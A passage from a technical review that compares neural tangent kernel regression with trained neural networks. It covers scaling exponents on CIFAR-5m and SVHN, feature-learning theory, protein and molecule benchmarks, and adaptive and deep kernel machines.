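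| Split | Best result in the 2021 benchmark | Kernel | Later convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mut-Des | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.757 |
| Des-Mut | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.832 |
| 1-vs-rest | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.485 |
| 2-vs-rest | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.798 |
| 7-vs-rest | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.742 |
| Low-vs-high | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.410 |

The kernel beat the best earlier result on three splits and did worse on the other three. It won and lost on the same splits against the later network, but its lead on Des-Mut shrank from 0.09 to about 0.01. Its lead on 1-vs-rest remained large, even though the network's score there varied considerably between starts (standard deviation 0.078).

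These results provide little evidence about scale. *Dataset-AAV-FLIP* (FarmerTao) lists 22,246 training sequences for the 2-vs-rest split, less than half the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The researchers chose the kernel's settings from 1,000 trials on 2,000 training examples. Settings with a low error at 100 examples usually had a low error at 2,000 too (correlation 0.918). But kernels can have different scaling exponents, so the best kernel at 2,000 examples need not be the best on a full training set.

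The second task, ogbg-molpcba, is to predict the results of up to 128 laboratory tests on small molecules. Adlam and colleagues represented each molecule as a graph of atoms, ignored bond features and trained on 350,000 examples. Their kernel, derived from a simple graph network, reached an average precision of 0.2651, where higher is better. Two plain finite graph networks had scored 0.2020 and 0.2266, and the leading method without additional data had scored 0.3012 as of January 2023.

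The paper's abstract describes the protein and molecule results as competitive with the state of the art, which is fair for the proteins but generous for the molecules. The conclusion refers to state-of-the-art results on both tasks. For proteins, this is true on three of the six splits. For molecules, it contradicts the results section, where the researchers acknowledge that their model falls short of the best method.

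## Do the kernels scale as well as trained networks?

The curves that Adlam and colleagues measured show that a model can follow a power law without learning features, but they leave open whether trained networks follow a power law with the same exponent. Adlam and colleagues fitted no exponent for a finite network on the same images. Their comparison with a ResNet-18 used only one training set size for the network, and estimating an exponent requires at least two.

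A difference in scaling exponents matters more as the dataset grows. Suppose a kernel and a network have the same error at 1,000 images, and the exponent is 0.2 for the kernel and 0.3 for the network. The kernel's error is then twice the network's at a million images and four times at a billion. The accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how the two compare at larger scales.

### A matched comparison

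Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, had already compared the exponents directly. Their task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, since two classes kept the kernel computations affordable. They trained three models:

- a finite Myrtle network with four convolutional layers, one dense layer and 64 channels in the first layer
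- the infinite NTK of the same architecture
- the "empirical" NTK, which uses the gradients of the finite network at its random starting weights and keeps them fixed.

All three coincide at infinite width if they are trained the same way, so the researchers trained all of them on the squared error by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of images. They used the same learning rate and momentum throughout and stopped each run at its lowest test error.

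The exponents for the classification error, the share of test images assigned to the wrong class, were 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite NTK and 0.185 for the empirical NTK. With ten times as much data, the network's error falls by 51%, the infinite kernel's by 39% and the empirical kernel's by 35%. Halving the infinite kernel's error takes about 26 times as much data.

The fitted formula, A(1/n + a)^β for n training images, lets the curve flatten at large n, which raises the exponent β above the plain log-log slope. The network's error fell from 15.0% at 500 images to 4.1% at 64,000, a log-log slope of 0.27. That is still steeper than 0.213, but the range covers only about two orders of magnitude, compared with four to five for Adlam and colleagues.

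Vyas and colleagues repeated the test with another convolutional network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The exponents were almost the same as before, at 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite NTK and 0.19 for the empirical NTK.

### Width and learning rate

The researchers then varied the network and its training on the dog and horse images. The infinite NTK's exponent was 0.213 in every case except without early stopping, when it was 0.219.

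| Network or training | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| Original set-up (width 64) | 0.307 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All images in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping (width 512) | 0.292 |

The network kept its advantage under every change except the most extreme, a learning rate 1,000 times lower, where its exponent fell slightly below that of the infinite kernel. Large steps therefore seem to account for most of the advantage, at least at this width. This fits earlier results by Lee and colleagues on large learning rates.

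It is less clear whether large steps are necessary. On a simple synthetic task, Vyas and colleagues lowered the learning rate until the results stopped changing, and the network still had a lower error than both kernels. The same test on images would have taken too much compute, so they left the question open.

With 4,000 training images, the empirical kernel's error fell towards the infinite kernel's as the width grew. The trained network's error also fell at first, but then began to rise towards the same level. The rise was stronger on the house numbers, where a training set of 1,000 images allowed widths of up to 4,096. Some rise is unavoidable in this set-up, because the network eventually becomes equivalent to the infinite kernel, which performs worse. The proof of equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually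 much smaller.

### Can a kernel borrow the network's features?

One could try to improve the kernel by letting a network learn features first. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on some images, computed its NTK at the final weights and used this "after-kernel" for a new regression. When the training and the regression used the same images, the regression was about as accurate as the network. So a kernel can match the trained network, but only after the network's training has shaped the kernel.

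A frozen after-kernel does not scale as well as the trained network. After-kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of 0.103 and 0.097 as the regression received more data, lower than the untrained kernel's 0.185. But the after-kernel kept improving as the network's training set grew from 500 to about a million images, even when the regression used only 500 images each time. Part of a network's gain from more data therefore comes from learning a better kernel, which the spectral account omits because it assumes fixed eigenfunctions.

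The researchers claim only that such settings exist, not that every dataset and architecture behaves this way. They compared each network only with its own NTK, so some other kernel might scale better.

The smaller study's exponent of 0.213 doesn't show that its kernel was better than Myrtle, for which Adlam and colleagues measured 0.13. The 0.13 describes squared error over ten classes and the 0.213 describes classification error over two, and these errors can fall at different rates. If the output for an image with label 1 moves from 0.6 to 0.9, its squared error drops from 0.16 to 0.01, but its classification error doesn't change because the image was already in the right class. The architectures also have different depths, and Adlam and colleagues solved the linear system with a tiny δ instead of stopping gradient descent early. Only exponents from the same study, such as 0.307 and 0.213,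 are comparable.

### Why learning features can change an exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a model simple enough for them to calculate how feature learning affects scaling. The model takes the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK as inputs. A matrix A mixes them into a limited number of features, and output weights w combine the features into a prediction. The model is an ordinary kernel method if A stays fixed, but training A along with w changes the kernel.

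The result depends on how hard the target is for the initial kernel. The researchers measure this by β, which is twice the source exponent r from the spectral account (and unrelated to the β in the fitted formula above). Output weights whose squares have a finite sum can represent the target if β is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Most of the real datasets measured fall in the hard group, with β below 1.

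With a fixed kernel, gradient descent takes time roughly 1/λ_k to learn the k-th component. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−b), it has learned about the first t^(1/b) components by time t, and the remaining loss is of order t^(−β). With a trainable A, a hard target creates a feedback loop. The output weights keep growing because no finite size is enough, and larger output weights make the prediction more sensitive to changes in A. The kernel therefore grows too, which speeds up learning.

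One can find the new exponent, χ, by requiring the two effects to be consistent. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), and the total amount of learning by time t grows as t^(2−χ) instead of t. Putting this in place of t in the fixed-kernel law gives a loss of t^(−β(2−χ)), so

χ = β(2 − χ), or χ = 2β/(1 + β).

For a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Bordelon and colleagues estimated β = 0.3 from the initial kernel. Feature learning should raise the exponent to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so that halving the loss takes 4.5 times as many training steps instead of 10 times as many. The measured curve on a million synthetic digits agreed well with this prediction. Feature learning almost doubles the exponent when β is close to zero but does not change it when β is 1 or more, although it can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

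These exponents describe training time, with new examples at every step. Feature learning also improves scaling with compute, which the researchers treat as parameters times training steps. With b = 1.5 and β = 0.3, the best division of compute between parameters and steps gives an exponent of 0.23 with feature learning and 0.18 without.

With a limited dataset, however, feature learning does not change how the loss scales with data. When the model trains to the end on D examples that it sees repeatedly, its loss on a hard target falls as D^(−bβ), the same as for a fixed kernel. The learned features are still combinations of the initial ones, and D examples still determine only about the first D components. Feature learning does get the model to its final loss sooner.

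So the model does not explain the gap in the data exponent that Vyas and colleagues found. Bordelon and colleagues raise the possibility that real networks build features that are not combinations of their initial ones. In their experiment on CIFAR-5m, the loss of a residual convolutional network first followed the predicted curve and later fell faster, which also suggests that the model is missing something.

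The same experiment also allows a rough check of the theory for kernels. For the untrained residual network, the part of the target beyond the k-th eigenfunction fell as k^(−0.15), so the spectral account predicts a data exponent of 0.15 for the corresponding kernel. Adlam and colleagues measured 0.13 for Myrtle on the same collection of images, which is close for a different architecture. The theory appears to describe fixed kernels quite well and to run into difficulty only with the trained network.

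In the model, χ increases with β, so an architecture with a better kernel should also give a better trained network. If this holds, kernels could be useful for comparing architectures even where their exponents are too small. The CIFAR-10 accuracies fit this prediction, with FC3 last and Myrtle first both as kernels and as finite networks, but three architectures are a weak test. Bordelon and colleagues also call for more testing.

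*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) later proved that regression with the NTK can need far more data than the best possible method. It studied a sawtooth function applied to its own output L times, which doubles the number of teeth each time. Regression with the NTK needs at least on the order of 4^L examples, or about a million for L = 10. For functions that a deep network can represent compactly, the best possible method needs a number of examples that grows only as a polynomial in L, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to match it. In the paper's experiments, the NTK was as good as a network or better on smooth targets. When the label depended on the parity of a few input coordinates, an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the NTK's.

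Photographs probably lie somewhere between these cases. How much a network gains over its kernel depends on the target, so a single ratio of exponents is unlikely to hold for all data.

### Is the optimiser to blame?

The usual explanation for the weakness of neural kernels is that they don't learn features, and the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) repeats it. Sernau (2024) disagrees in *Infinite Width Models That Work*. He argues that an infinitely wide network already contains every feature its hidden layers could learn, so the last layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. He proves that one can replace any change in the hidden layers with a suitable change in the last layer.

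On this view, kernels do badly because they correspond to training with plain gradient descent, while most modern networks train with Adam, an optimiser that adds momentum and adapts the size of its steps. Sernau derived a kernel method that follows a variant of Adam and tested it in a six-layer language model, where it replaced the fully connected blocks. The new kernel closely matched blocks whose first weight matrix stayed frozen, while the standard NTK did worse than them. Those blocks could not learn features either, so the lack of feature learning cannot explain that part of the gap.

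That is a good argument that the optimiser matters, but the title's broader claim goes beyond the experiment. Matching a frozen block does not show that the kernel matches a fully trained one, and the tests used finite widths. The proof covers which functions the model can represent, but not how many examples it needs to find them, which is what the data exponent measures.

The optimiser also cannot explain the gap in the matched comparison, because Vyas and colleagues used the same optimiser to train the network and both kernels. It may still affect other exponents. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) studies this effect in models of increasing width with fixed random features, but does not determine whether feature learning would strengthen or weaken it.

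### Predicting the curve from the data

Even if networks scale better, kernels have the advantage that their learning curves can be calculated. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) does this for CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet without building a kernel matrix. The calculation needs only the covariance of the pixels and a decomposition of the target into polynomials.

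Their method treats the images as if they came from a Gaussian distribution. The covariance gives a set of independent directions, each with its own variance. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials in the coordinates along these directions. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a product of variances times a coefficient that depends only on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, if two directions have variances of 0.5 and 0.1, the product of their coordinates has an eigenvalue of 0.05 times the coefficient for degree two. The quadratic polynomial in the first direction alone has an eigenvalue of 0.25 times the same coefficient, so regression needs fewer images to learn it.

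The approximation works only for kernels determined by the lengths of two inputs and their inner product. FC3 is such a kernel, so its similarity scores stay the same if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. The method does not apply to CV8 and Myrtle, the two kernels that scaled best, because they compare neighbouring pixels and shuffling changes their scores. The approximation is also less accurate on simpler data, such as MNIST and tabular data, whose distributions are less like a Gaussian.

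Karkada and colleagues also trained fully connected networks that learn features, using one polynomial at a time as the target. The networks learned the polynomials in the order that the kernel's eigenvalues predict, but the time needed grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue. Under gradient descent with a fixed kernel, it grows as 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would take the network 10 times as long and the kernel 100 times as long. The calculation of Bordelon and colleagues gives the same square root for very hard targets.

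### Kernels that adapt

A kernel can adapt to the training data even at infinite width. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) scales down the network's output more strongly as the width grows, so the hidden layers must change substantially to fit the labels, however wide they are. With a penalty on large weights, or with noise in the training, the final network still predicts by a kernel formula, but the kernel depends on the training labels.

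On two classes of CIFAR-10, these adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the fixed ones at larger sample sizes. With very few examples, the fixed kernels could do better because the adaptive ones overfitted. The tests were small, and Lauditi and colleagues fitted no data exponents. But their result shows that infinite width by itself is not the obstacle, since the fixed kernel comes from a particular way of taking the limit.

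Deep kernel machines apply a similar idea to a full image benchmark. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) trains the similarity matrix at each layer. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises differences between each matrix and the one the ordinary NNGP recursion would produce. Without data, only the penalty would matter, and training would give the fixed kernel. To keep the computation manageable, the method learns a small set of artificial reference points instead of using the full matrix for all training images.

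This model reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 77 GPU hours, compared with 91.2% for the tuned kernel of Adlam and colleagues. In *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024), the same team added random noise to the learned matrices during training to reduce overfitting, and used faster, less precise arithmetic to allow longer training. Accuracy rose to 94.5%, close to the roughly 95% they report for standard residual networks.

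The gain supports the view that fixed kernels lose accuracy because they cannot learn representations. But the deep kernel machines also used an architecture modelled on residual networks instead of Myrtle, which may explain part of the gain. Accuracy at one dataset size also doesn't determine the scaling exponent. A useful next experiment would be to train a deep kernel machine and its fixed kernel on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-5m and compare the slopes.

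### When equal exponents would not be enough

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, tracked the NTK of finite networks on standard vision tasks as they increased the data or the model size. They found similar scaling exponents even when the internal changes went in opposite directions, so if a kernel and a network had the same exponent, that alone would not show that they improve for the same reason.

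They also measured how feature learning fades as networks widen. In their set-ups, the largest width at which networks still learned features was less than a tenth of the typical width of a large language model. But this threshold comes from vision experiments, and Lauditi and colleagues show that a different scaling of the output preserves feature learning at any width, so it doesn't follow that language models behave like fixed kernels. Whether a wide network behaves like its kernel depends on how its designers scale the weights and the learning rate, as well as on its width.
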